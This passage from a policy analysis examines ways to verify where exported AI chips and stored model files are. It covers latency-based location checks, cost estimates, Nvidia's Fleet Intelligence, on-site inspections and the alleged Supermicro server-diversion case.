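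A smuggler can refuse to answer, but then cannot prove that the chip is in the right place. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that deliberately delaying the answer would widen the range of possible locations, perhaps to the whole globe, and that regulators could treat such a wide range as a warning. But many chips that have not been smuggled will also fail the test because they are in storage, broken or behind a firewall that blocks the landmark's messages.

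The test's usefulness depends on how many chips fail it even though they haven't been smuggled. As an invented example, suppose that buyers in Malaysia have 1,000 registered chips and that smugglers have taken 20 of them to China. If all 20 fail the test, and 30 of the other 980 also fail, inspectors have 50 chips to investigate. Two in five of those will have been smuggled, compared with one in 50 if the inspectors choose chips at random. If 500 of the other chips failed instead of 30, fewer than one in 25 of the chips to investigate would have been smuggled.

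The regulator needs to know where each chip is supposed to be before it can run the test. IAPS therefore proposes combining the test with a central register of chips, their owners and their expected locations.

### How several landmarks narrow the area

Each landmark that gets a reply adds a circle, and the chip must be inside all of them. Suppose the chip that answered Singapore in 8 milliseconds also answers a landmark in Bangkok in 14 milliseconds, which puts it within 2,100 km of Bangkok. This rules out Jakarta, about 2,300 km from Bangkok, but not Kuala Lumpur or Ho Chi Minh City. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur then gets a reply in 2 milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 km of Kuala Lumpur, which rules out Ho Chi Minh City, about 1,000 km away.

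The Kuala Lumpur circle lies entirely inside the other two, so if all three landmarks are honest, the verifier doesn't need the ones in Singapore and Bangkok. One nearby landmark is more useful than dozens of distant ones, but the distant ones still provide a check in case the nearby one is faulty or an attacker has taken it over.

Alpay and Alpay's measurements show the difference that nearby landmarks make. They first measured the delay between a rented machine, supposedly in Sofia, and 30 landmarks. The tightest bound placed the machine within 3,168 km of a landmark. This ruled out nine other cities, from New York to Sydney, but not Reykjavik, which they ruled out using information about the machine's network.

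They then tested a rented Nvidia B200 with RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices, and got 169 responses. They discarded one because the reply was so fast that the device's registered position had to be wrong. From the rest, they estimated the machine's position to within 44 km of its stated data centre. The nearest device measured a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, so the machine could be at most 79 km away if the signal travelled through fibre, or about 120 km if it travelled at the full speed of light. For an older V100 with no device so close, the estimate was within 270 km.

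In these tests, the devices timed the host machine's ordinary network connection. The replies didn't contain anything that only the GPU could have produced, so the measurements located the computer that answered rather than the chip. Alpay and Alpay add a separate fingerprint of the GPU, based on tiny differences in how fast its parts reach its memory. They argue that this ties the location to the chip, but the timed messages didn't carry the fingerprint.

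### Bounds and estimates

Internet traffic rarely travels in a straight line, so the physical bound is usually much larger than the true distance. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists two technical challenges for this method: converting delay into distance and combining the results from several landmarks.

The usual solution is to calibrate by having the landmarks ping one another. The distances between them are known, so the measurements show what distance normally goes with a given delay in that region. The implementation plan uses these measurements to draw a curve that about 95% of the observations fall below, and treats the curve as the greatest likely distance for a given delay.

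This gives smaller areas, but an estimate from past traffic can't prove that a chip is inside them. About one observation in twenty lies outside the curve even when nobody is cheating. IAPS warns that an adversary with private fibre could get faster replies than ordinary internet traffic does. The adversary's chip could then be farther away than the estimate allows, but still within the limit set by the speed of light. A verifier could reasonably use the estimate to choose which chips to investigate, and rely on the speed-of-light limit for anything it states as fact.

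IAPS puts the precision of timing methods at between about 10 km and 1,000 km. The implementation plan cites earlier research that was accurate to within about 100 km in Europe, using 80 landmarks, and similarly precise in the United States, using 450. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not enough near some borders. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, so one extra millisecond can make the circle reach both shores. The plan recommends especially dense networks of landmarks there and around the border between the two Koreas.

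Variation between honest replies causes a similar problem. If the verifier expects honest chips to pass every time, it has to set the limit for their slowest replies, which leaves room for a dishonest owner whose replies are normally faster. Rajaraman and colleagues express this room as a distance:

extra distance = v·(T − T_min)/2

where T is the slowest reply the verifier accepts and T_min is the fastest reply from an honest chip. Each millisecond of difference leaves room for about 100 km in fibre. In their simulations of an otherwise idle mobile network, the difference was 39 milliseconds on ordinary 5G, or about 3,900 km, and 2.6 milliseconds on a special low-latency service, or about 260 km. Their system would need a radio inside every chip's package and a private mobile cell at every site, and they have tested it only in simulation.

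The proposal sets the time limit T so that one honest reply in a thousand fails. A regulator checking 1,000 chips every hour would then see about 24 false failures a day. The proposal therefore flags a chip only when at least nine of its last thousand replies have failed.

### The H100 demonstration

At least one demonstration has used real AI chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that it succeeded with Nvidia's H100s, using landmarks on Google Cloud Run, a service for running programs in Google's data centres. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, also mention an H100 prototype, which they call "rudimentary". Neither account gives the accuracy of the location estimates. The demonstration is evidence that the method can run on an existing chip and that rented servers can act as landmarks,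 but it provides little evidence of how well a system covering hundreds of thousands of chips would perform.

Renting the landmarks also brings back an earlier problem, because a verifier who rents one in Google's Singapore region has to trust Google about where that server is. If it were in Jakarta, the verifier would draw the circle around the wrong city, and the chip's signature would still be valid. The misplaced device in Alpay and Alpay's test shows that such errors occur. Timing signals between the landmarks can reveal some of them, and the implementation plan uses a method that stays accurate even if a fraction of the landmarks report false information.

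### Two estimates of the cost

IAPS concluded in 2024 that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald cite the same report for a much larger sum: under $1 million to develop the firmware, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. According to Transformer, the annual figure comes from 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 each.

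At that price, $1 million would pay for ten landmarks for four years and leave nothing for the firmware. The lower estimate therefore makes sense only for a small network, such as one that checks whether chips have reached a few restricted countries. IAPS treats this check as easier than locating chips anywhere in the world. Avellar and Grunewald note that even the larger sum is small next to the profits of the major chip makers.

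The most thorough assessment so far is *Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen published in September 2026 at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They are more cautious about the cost, which they call "feasible but non-trivial".

Feldgoise told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria used to judge methods of locating chips: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. The other methods included mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, satellite positioning, and estimates based on which networks a chip connects to. These all fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. Satellite positioning, for example, can be accurate to about three metres in good conditions, but according to IAPS, faking a GPS signal can cost as little as $200.

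The CSET team compared pings with physical inspections by simulating more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and detection rates. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. The result therefore doesn't depend much on any single price, but it could still depend on assumptions common to all the scenarios, such as how smugglers would respond.

CSET therefore prefers a central ping system, with physical inspections to follow up its leads. It recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. To avoid conflicts of interest, it wants an independent third party to run the landmarks, with certification from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency in charge of export controls. CSET would let companies try different methods before BIS decides whether to require a particular one. Meanwhile,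 *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia has begun requiring cloud operators outside the United States to run Nvidia's own tool.

Avellar and Grunewald also recommend pings as a first check, followed by video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. But they disagree with CSET about mail-in inspections, in which BIS would order the owner of a randomly chosen chip to send it to a nearby US embassy within a day or two. They rate this method as highly effective, while CSET finds it not secure enough.

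### The shortcomings CSET describes

CSET expects pings to generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. It also says the method has "significant shortcomings", which limit its value and have received too little attention.

According to R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (November 2026), by Dalton, CSET found that some controlled chips lack the protected hardware that the method relies on. CSET considered three ways for a chip to sign its replies. Ordinary software would be the cheapest and least secure. New hardware would be the most secure but couldn't help with chips already sold. CSET recommended firmware as a compromise.

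Timing checks also require chips to be online. CSET acknowledges that chips can lose their connection, and Avellar and Grunewald add that pings can't detect smuggling during shipping or storage, before anyone installs the chip. This is a serious gap because smugglers often divert chips on the way to the buyer. Whoever runs the system would know only that a chip had never reported, and would have to decide how long to wait before treating that as suspicious.

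IAPS thinks the method would deter most smugglers, but that moderately and highly capable adversaries could still manipulate it. It expects that a central register would make large-scale evasion impractical for most groups other than governments. Evasion by a government may be the hardest case for the US, which wants to keep the chips from another state.

### Objections about feasibility and security

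The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require location verification for exported AI chips. In July 2025, industry groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet asked Congress to reconsider what they called "burdensome" tracking requirements, according to Transformer. They wanted a full review of technical feasibility first and warned that the bill might cost too much and still fail.

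Part of the disagreement is about time. The bill would take effect 180 days after becoming law, whereas major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. Supporters reply that no redesign is necessary. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a former Intel firmware engineer, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's chips already have the necessary key and the update should not be much work. IAPS estimates that deployment could take as little as six months. The H100 demonstration supports Petrie's view that the existing hardware is capable, but a prototype takes much less work than firmware that has to run reliably in other companies' data centres.

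Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that tracking isn't feasible at scale and that proxies could easily redirect or disable the pings. A proxy normally adds delay, which widens the circle in which the chip could be but doesn't make it appear to be elsewhere. Hoefer is right that an owner can block the pings, in which case the method yields only a suspicion. He also argues that responsible American companies would bear most of the burden, including dealing with false alarms. That seems likely, and it is a reason to judge the method by how many chips fail the check even though they are where their owners say they are.

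Dalton objects that tracking could make the chips less secure. The signing would take place in the chip's TEE, and he argues that giving the TEE a path to the network would create a vulnerability and defeat its purpose. Attackers could also target the landmarks by overloading them or interfering with their timing.

The flaws that Google found in Intel's TDX show that new firmware in a protected area is a real risk. But Dalton overstates how much would change, because confidential GPUs already sign nonces that reach them from outside through the host machine. Avellar and Grunewald propose only a limited interface for challenges and replies, and in the implementation plan the host's processor passes on messages that the GPU has signed. The plan guards against attacks on the landmarks by spreading the landmarks across several providers and repeating the measurements, since most attempts to overload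 a server last only hours.

A data centre has to let the landmarks' messages through its firewall. This is a small change for an ordinary cloud company, but awkward for an operator that keeps its machines off the internet to protect model weights.

### Objections about privacy and trust

Privacy critics have compared location verification to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government proposal to build a backdoor into encrypted communications. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress replied in AI Frontiers that a ping would reveal nothing about how a customer uses the chip, "not even where exactly the chip is". Other supporters point out that people already accept location features in their phones.

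Burga's description of the measurement is fair, since a nonce and a signature contain none of the customer's data and a circle several hundred kilometres wide is too large to identify a building. But the measurement also reveals the machine's network address and when it is online to the landmarks, and somebody has to keep the register of owners and expected locations. Those records could be more sensitive than the pings.

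Foreign buyers may be harder to reassure. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips could reveal their location and be shut down remotely, according to a statement reproduced in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025). Nvidia replied that its chips contain no backdoors or kill switches. Transformer reports that Nvidia fears losing the trust of overseas customers, who might turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei.

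Measuring a chip's distance doesn't require a way to switch it off. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, says that the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes only says that nobody may read the bill as requiring them. Some supporters of location verification want more than measurement. IAPS discusses disabling or slowing chips whose location the regulator can't confirm, and the implementation plan suggests the same once the system has proved accurate. A buyer in another country could reasonably worry that a feature installed for timing would later be used for other purposes.

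AI Frontiers suggests that the feature could also help sales by making the US government more willing to approve exports to countries with a high smuggling risk. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger probably depends on the buyer. A company that can't get an export licence without location checks has more reason to accept them than one that can already buy freely.

### The key, the data and the customer

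The landmark measures the distance to whatever holds the chip's private key. If somebody has extracted that key, as researchers did with Intel's attestation keys in TEE.fail, another device can answer while the chip is somewhere else. Petrie says that Nvidia's key is part of the chip and would take highly specialised tools to remove. Because of this risk, Tee and Happel propose in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* to identify each GPU by its physical characteristics instead. They recognised individual GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

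For the developer in California, a timed reply would limit how far away the machine's key could be, which neither an attestation report nor a Platform Ownership Endorsement can do. If a landmark in Frankfurt gets a reply from the key in 1 millisecond, the key is within 150 km. A machine in Virginia, about 6,500 km away, would need at least 43 milliseconds, so the operator couldn't secretly forward the key request there and still pass the test. The developer would have to check that the timed reply and the attestation report came from the same machine. The 150 km circle also reaches just across the French border, so the test wouldn't quite satisfy a rule that the machine must be in Germany. And if the technician from the earlier example took the server to a garage in Frankfurt's suburbs, it could still answer in time.

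Timing signals limit how far away the chip can be, but not where the weights or other data the machine processes can be. The chip's replies would take just as long if software on the same machine were sending a copy of the weights to another continent.

The test also does not show who is using the chip. Hoefer gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The implementation plan excludes from its scope adversaries who rent chips in permitted countries.

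## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and on-site inspections

CSET wants an independent body to run the servers that time AI chips' replies, but many cloud companies outside the United States will face a check run by Nvidia, which sells the chips. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "non-US Neocloud providers" to use Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for data centre chips. A neocloud is a newer cloud company that mainly rents out GPUs, unlike AWS or Microsoft, which sell many other services. Nvidia described the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for audits by BIS, the US export control agency.

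### What the software collects

The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each GPU server. The agent reads the state of the machine and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, and the operator sees the results on a dashboard. According to Nvidia's introduction to the service, the agent gathers data on the server, its GPUs, the links between them and the network. Most of this is maintenance data, such as power use, temperature, memory errors and how busy each chip is. The service is free, and Nvidia promotes it as a way to find failing or idle chips.

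The agent can't change the server's settings. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code, and an operator can save a sample of the output to see what data the agent sends off-site. That should reassure customers who worry about hidden kill switches, at least in this program.

Fleet Intelligence identifies a GPU from inventory data that its agent reads from the server and from the GPU's signed attestation report, which Nvidia's attestation service passes or fails. This attestation check runs daily or whenever the operator requests it, but only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, Nvidia's two newest generations. For the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, Fleet Intelligence collects health data but offers no attestation, so Nvidia has to rely on what the operator's server reports about the chip.

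A pass is good evidence that a genuine GPU with approved firmware answered that day, but not of which country it was in.

### Where the location comes from

Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* says that a newly enrolled machine appears on the dashboard within about five minutes, with its "compute zone" marked as unassigned. A compute zone is a group of machines in similar locations, such as a data centre, a state or a country. The customer creates the zones and assigns machines to them. Version 1.1 of the guide does not describe any way to measure where a machine is.

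If the zone entered by the owner were the only source of location, a server in Shenzhen assigned to a zone called "Malaysia" would appear in every report as a server in Malaysia, even though its GPU's signature was genuine.

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service uses server data and communications latency to assess whether chips are at authorised locations. Latency would give Nvidia evidence that a distant operator can't fake because, as with pings, signals can't travel faster than light. The strength of that evidence would depend on where Nvidia's servers are and on whether the GPU itself signs the reply that Nvidia times.

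Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That would not be enough to tell Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait.

Nvidia can also see the IP address each agent connects from, but a dishonest operator can route its traffic through another country. A BIS auditor who receives a Fleet Intelligence report listing a location as "Malaysia" would therefore need to know whether that location came from a timed and signed reply, an IP address or the customer's own settings.

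### From an optional tool to a requirement

Nvidia introduced the software in December 2025 under the title "Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia confirmed to Reuters at the time that the tool could indicate which country chips were in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling. The service became generally available in 2026.

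In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, still opposed the Chip Security Act, arguing that its tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who co-sponsors the bill, said to MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the measures. He recalled their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this."

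Foster also said that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account. So the evidence is one legislator's memory of private conversations about a bill he supports. His account is still plausible, because someone had already shown that H100s can answer timed challenges, and Nvidia announced its own requirement 18 days after the interview.

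Nvidia's agreement that "we can do this" doesn't necessarily mean that it could ping every chip it has exported. According to Newsroom America, the bill as drafted would accept facility inspections, written assurances from companies or ping-based signals, and almost any company can provide a written assurance.

Nvidia gave no start date for the new requirement, according to Voltgrid News. As announced, it applies to neoclouds outside the United States, which excludes American neoclouds, the large established clouds, and universities or companies that buy servers for their own use. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, compared with the hundreds of thousands the company says it runs in its own cloud service.

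A larger problem is that a smuggler has no reason to install the agent, so the useful signal is a chip missing from the dashboard. As with pings, noticing a missing chip requires a list of the chips that buyers are supposed to have. If a Malaysian neocloud has bought 10,000 GPUs and enrolled 9,000, Nvidia would at least know to ask about the other 1,000.

Nvidia may not have such a list. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company sells chips to computer makers, whose servers then go to data centres and clouds, and that there are "sources of leakages" along the way. *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026) includes a transcript of this part of the hearing. Requiring neoclouds to enrol their chips could help, because Nvidia would then have a record from the end of the supply chain as well as the beginning.

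### Who gains from a clean result

The operator controls the server the agent runs on, and Nvidia controls the service that receives the data and decides whether a chip has passed. In its announcement, Nvidia says the customer verifies the products' identity and location for BIS, and does not mention the agency receiving the data directly. Both companies benefit if the check finds no problems.

An operator may need a clean result to get more chips. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia. He told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that if promising to use the tool would help to get approvals, "then, by all means, we're going to do it". His willingness isn't suspicious, but a smuggler would make the same promise, so it doesn't help BIS tell smugglers from honest operators.

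Nvidia makes money by selling chips, and it may lose a customer it wrongly accuses. If it misses a smuggler, it has already been paid, and it suffers only if someone else discovers the diversion.

That second cost has gone up, however. In November Nvidia's board set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls, and the company is hiring a chief compliance officer who will report to both the chief executive and the board. In his written testimony to the senators, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said that Fleet Intelligence would help to "detect and prevent chip smuggling", and that no company could stop smuggling alone. The new committee and compliance post give Nvidia's investigators more standing inside the company, but the checks still aren't independent, because everyone involved works for Nvidia or sits on its board.

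Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks. C4ADS also found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. At the hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying when he said he had counted all of Megaspeed's chips, since some were now "reportedly" turning up in Shanghai. Huang testified that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, that recent press reports had raised more questions, and that Nvidia was still investigating.

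Warren's accusation is not a finding, and a seller could count every chip correctly and still be wrong about where they were a month later. But the count came from the company that sold the chips. According to Hendrix's (2026) *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, lawmakers also questioned Huang about an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Huang denied ever giving her sensitive or confidential information. Even if all his answers were accurate, relying mainly on a supplier for information about a large customer is a poor arrangement for a government.

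BIS could reduce its dependence on Nvidia without building a new tool. The GPUs sign their reports, so the agency could send its own nonces and check the replies itself instead of accepting a pass or fail from Nvidia's service. It would still have to trust Nvidia's certificates and reference values, but not Nvidia's judgement about a customer. These checks would identify which chips replied, but to verify their location BIS would still need landmark servers it trusted or an inspector on site.

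### How many chips go missing

Nobody now disputes that smuggling happens, but the amount is much harder to establish. Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang told the committee he "regretfully" believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled.

C4ADS searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. It also found 50 shipments in trade data, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At $30,000 a chip, those shipments would amount to roughly 450 chips.

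US prosecutors allege that one group diverted servers worth at least $510 million in a few weeks of 2025, about 38 times the value of all 50 shipments combined. In a separate case, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes three people who allegedly sought millions of dollars' worth of controlled chips from a California company to send to China through Thailand.

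C4ADS warns that its findings almost certainly understate the total, because it could count only chips mentioned in public documents, and competent smugglers keep their chips out of those documents. The prosecutors' figures may be too high, because they are unproven and come from cases large enough to attract an investigation. Together, these sources suggest that the true amount is far above what anyone can count from public records, but they don't provide a usable estimate of how far.

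### What inspectors do

Sending somebody to look is the oldest way to find out where a chip is, and still one of the best. BIS calls its visits end-use checks. A pre-licence check, done before the agency approves an export, mainly establishes whether the buyer is a real business that could plausibly use the goods. In a post-shipment verification, an officer visits to see whether the goods are where the buyer said they would be and whether the buyer is using them as declared. The officer compares the machines with the sales documents, usually by serial number, and talks to the staff.

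Nvidia also uses the term "post-shipment verification" for its own visits to customers, which it says will continue alongside Fleet Intelligence. If a customer's answers are unsatisfactory, Nvidia can stop supplying it, while BIS can refuse licences or begin an investigation that could end in a criminal trial. Neither can force entry to a building in another country. BIS needs the cooperation of the buyer and, in practice, of the host government.

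Inspectors don't need to look at every server. Suppose the Malaysian neocloud has 1,250 servers with eight GPUs each, and an inspector picks n of them at random from the manufacturer's list and asks to see each one. If a fraction f of the servers has gone missing, the chance of picking at least one missing server is about

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of the servers are missing, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If 0.5% are missing, or about six servers, the chance falls to roughly one in four. A morning's inspection can therefore expose large-scale diversion but will probably miss a small theft. The inspector has to choose the sample, because an operator would leave out the missing machines.

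The number of sites is a bigger constraint than the number of servers. Avellar and Grunewald describe on-site inspections as effective but labour-intensive and costly, and would reserve them for high-risk exports. They write that, as of July 2026, BIS was struggling to carry out even its existing checks, largely because of a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the agency in the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar and Grunewald think this would still leave a gap. That sum would have to pay for the agency's work on all controlled products, not only AI chips.

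Suppose, using invented figures, that a team of two officers needs a week to inspect each site, including travel and paperwork, and can do this for 40 weeks a year. If their region has 200 sites, they can visit each one only once every five years. Doubling the staff would still leave two and a half years between visits, and someone with a truck can empty a server room in a night.

A cheaper option is a video inspection, in which an auditor directs an employee with a camera around the data centre. Avellar and Grunewald warn that the operator can stage what the camera sees, or even use AI to produce the video. They also discuss independent auditors accredited by BIS, who could make many more visits than the agency's own officers. No such accreditation exists yet. If the exporters chose and paid these auditors, their audits would have the same weakness as those that cloud providers commission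 of themselves, unless BIS could withdraw a careless auditor's accreditation.

### The Supermicro servers

On 19 March 2026, US prosecutors made public a criminal case that concerns this kind of visit. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* sets out the allegations against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. The release calls the company involved only "the U.S. Manufacturer", but CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation* identifies it as Supermicro, a Californian server maker. Liaw co-founded Supermicro and was a board member and senior vice president, Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Sun was an outside broker.

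According to the prosecutors, the three arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to order servers with controlled GPUs, supposedly for its own use, and then had the servers sent on to China. False documents allegedly convinced Supermicro's compliance staff that the Southeast Asian company was the real customer. That company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors specifically allege that $510 million worth of servers were diverted to China between late April and mid-May 2025, though press reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the value of the smuggled goods.

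Supermicro did send auditors. Prosecutors allege that the defendants arranged for thousands of non-working replicas of the company's servers to be displayed where the real ones were supposed to be. One such audit, they say, took place in August 2025, after the real servers had left for China. Later, before an inspection by the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, Sun and another broker allegedly moved labels and serial number stickers onto the replicas at a rented warehouse. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing it.

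The Department of Justice describes this as an attempt to pass the government's inspection. It does not disclose what the inspectors saw or concluded, so the case does not show that replicas fooled BIS. It also says that the indictment contains only allegations and that the defendants are presumed innocent. When the release came out, Liaw and Sun had been arrested and Chang was a fugitive.

Supermicro said it had been told of the indictment and was not a defendant, according to CRN. Bloomberg Government's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026) reports that Liaw left the board. In April, two other board members were leading an internal investigation (Gerut, *Supermicro launches internal probe after cofounder's arrest*, 2026).

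Prosecutors describe Supermicro's compliance team as a victim of the scheme, honestly trying to find diverted servers while one of the company's most senior executives worked to hide them. If they are right, an insider weakened the audit, in addition to the company's own interests as the seller. An executive in that position may know which customers the auditors doubt and what would satisfy them. Government inspectors are less exposed to this risk, which is the best argument for not leaving inspections to vendors.

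### Serial numbers, signatures and surprise

A serial number connects a machine to a sale. Without it, an inspector who counts 1,250 servers can't tell whether they are the ones the manufacturer exported or older ones the operator borrowed for the day. But a serial number on a sticker doesn't prove that the server underneath is the one that was sold. If the allegations in the Supermicro case are true, the replicas would have passed both a count and a label check.

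The replicas would have failed any test that required computation. A replica has no working GPU and therefore no private key, so it can't sign a nonce. An inspector who picks 60 servers, has the staff switch them on and requests a signed report from each GPU will find out at once whether the servers are genuine. If the manufacturer has recorded which GPUs it put in which server, the inspector can also tell from the report whether somebody has removed the original chips and left the case behind.

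This has practical difficulties. The servers in the Supermicro case were supposedly in storage, where it may be hard to turn them on, because a server with eight modern GPUs needs far more power than an ordinary wall socket provides. The inspector also has to rule out a reply relayed from the real server in another country, and can do so by disconnecting the network cable during the test. Fleet Intelligence can't currently be used for such a test on an H100 because it doesn't offer attestation for that generation, although the chip itself can sign.

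Short-notice inspections give a dishonest operator less time to prepare. An operator that has sent its servers to China needs time to obtain replicas, label them and put them in place, whereas an honest one can show its servers at an hour's notice because they are already in the racks. In the case that prosecutors describe, the accused had enough warning before the government's visit to unpack and relabel machines. Complete surprise is rare abroad, where an officer may need permission from the host government and will certainly need someone on site to let them in. Even so, cutting the notice from two weeks to two days would make staging thousands of machines much harder. It would also help if the export licence required the buyer to admit inspectors at short notice, because a refusal would then itself breach the licence.

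An inspection can also be useful when it doesn't expose smuggling at the time, because having to deceive inspectors can make smuggling more expensive and leave more evidence. The alleged smugglers had to acquire thousands of replicas, rent warehouse space for them and involve more people, and investigators obtained video of them doing this.

An inspection cannot stop servers from being moved afterwards. Daily signed reports are better at that, and they catch different mistakes. If the Southeast Asian company had been required to enrol its servers in something like Fleet Intelligence, with attestation and a real measurement of distance, the replicas could not have reported at all. The genuine servers would have either stopped reporting or answered too slowly for machines in Southeast Asia. Any of these would have given the auditors a reason to check more than serial numbers when they visited.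 Fleet Intelligence did not exist in August 2025, and it is not yet clear how much of this Nvidia's requirement will achieve.

Like pings, an inspection doesn't establish who is using the hardware. Senator Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, opened the December hearing with reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. An inspector can also match all 1,250 servers to their paperwork and still not know whether one of them holds a copy of someone's model weights.

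## Testing where stored files are, and the problem of extra copies

The checks described so far locate machines. In *Do You Know Where Your Cloud Files Are?*, Benson, Dowsley and Shacham (2011) looked for a way to locate files without relying on the provider's word. They were worried about too few copies. A customer of S3, Amazon's storage service, may expect copies in several data centres, but a provider that secretly kept them all in one building could lose every copy in a flood.

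Their method inferred location from response times. They tried it on CloudFront, Amazon's network for delivering copies of files from sites near users, and could tell which CloudFront site was serving research computers across the continental United States. Amazon wasn't trying to hide anything in this test. In *GoAT*, Maram, Bentov and colleagues (2021) object that earlier work on locating files relied on assumptions that a dishonest provider could violate, such as that its data centres are linked by ordinary internet connections.

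A fast reply is also no evidence about a file unless the reply depends on what is in the file.

### Random questions about a file

A proof of retrievability tests whether a provider still has a file by asking about parts of it that the provider can't predict. Asking only for the file's hash isn't enough, because the provider could compute the hash once, keep the 32 bytes and delete the file.

Suppose the AI developer in California has a two-terabyte file of encrypted weights stored in Frankfurt. Before uploading the file, it split it into blocks of about three kilobytes and attached a signature to each. To test the server, the developer picks 100 blocks at random. The server combines those blocks and their signatures into one short reply, which the developer can check without keeping a copy of the file.

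If a fraction f of the blocks is missing, the provider passes with probability

(1 − f)¹⁰⁰

A provider that has lost 5% of the file will pass the test less than 1% of the time, but one that has lost 1%, which is still 20 gigabytes, will pass 37% of the time. The developer can make such small losses recoverable by adding redundant data before uploading, so that about a third of the stored data is enough to rebuild the file. The provider would then have to lose about two thirds of the stored data before the file couldn't be rebuilt, and its chance of passing after such a loss would be less than one in 10⁴⁷. This method requires three times as much storage.

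A correct reply shows that the server can access the whole file, but the server may be doing so over a network. A server in Frankfurt could fetch the 100 blocks from Virginia and still reply in roughly a tenth of a second.

### Adding a time limit

In *GeoProof*, Albeshri, Boyd and Nieto (2012) used a trusted device close to the provider's disks to send random questions with a time limit for answering. The limit has to allow for reading the disk. If an ordinary disk needs 10 milliseconds to find a block, a provider with a much faster disk could spend most of that time fetching the block through fibre from up to 1,000 km away. A later version of GeoProof reduced the server's computation during the test, which leaves the provider less time to exploit.

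Some other schemes assume that the file is near whichever landmark gets the fastest reply. Abbas and Aslam point out in *Enforcing Data Geolocation Policies in Public Clouds using Trusted Computing* that the provider can make the file seem to be near any landmark it chooses by delaying its replies to all the others.

*Proofs of Data Residency* (2017) splits the problem into two steps. The verifier first uses timing to locate a server. It then asks the server random questions about the file and times the answers to check that the file is on the server's own drives. A server that had to fetch the data from another machine would answer more slowly.

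Maram and colleagues' system, GoAT, doesn't need landmark servers of its own. It uses existing internet servers, called anchors, that return the current time with a signature. A test goes as follows:

1. The provider's machine asks an anchor for the time and gets a signed reply.
2. It uses the signature, which it couldn't have predicted, to choose which blocks to read.
3. It computes a short fingerprint of those blocks and sends it to the anchor.
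4. The anchor signs the fingerprint together with the new time.

The difference between the two times limits how far from the anchor the blocks could have been, and anyone can check the signatures afterwards. The machine computes the full proof of retrievability later, because computing it between the two requests would increase the time difference and therefore the possible distance.

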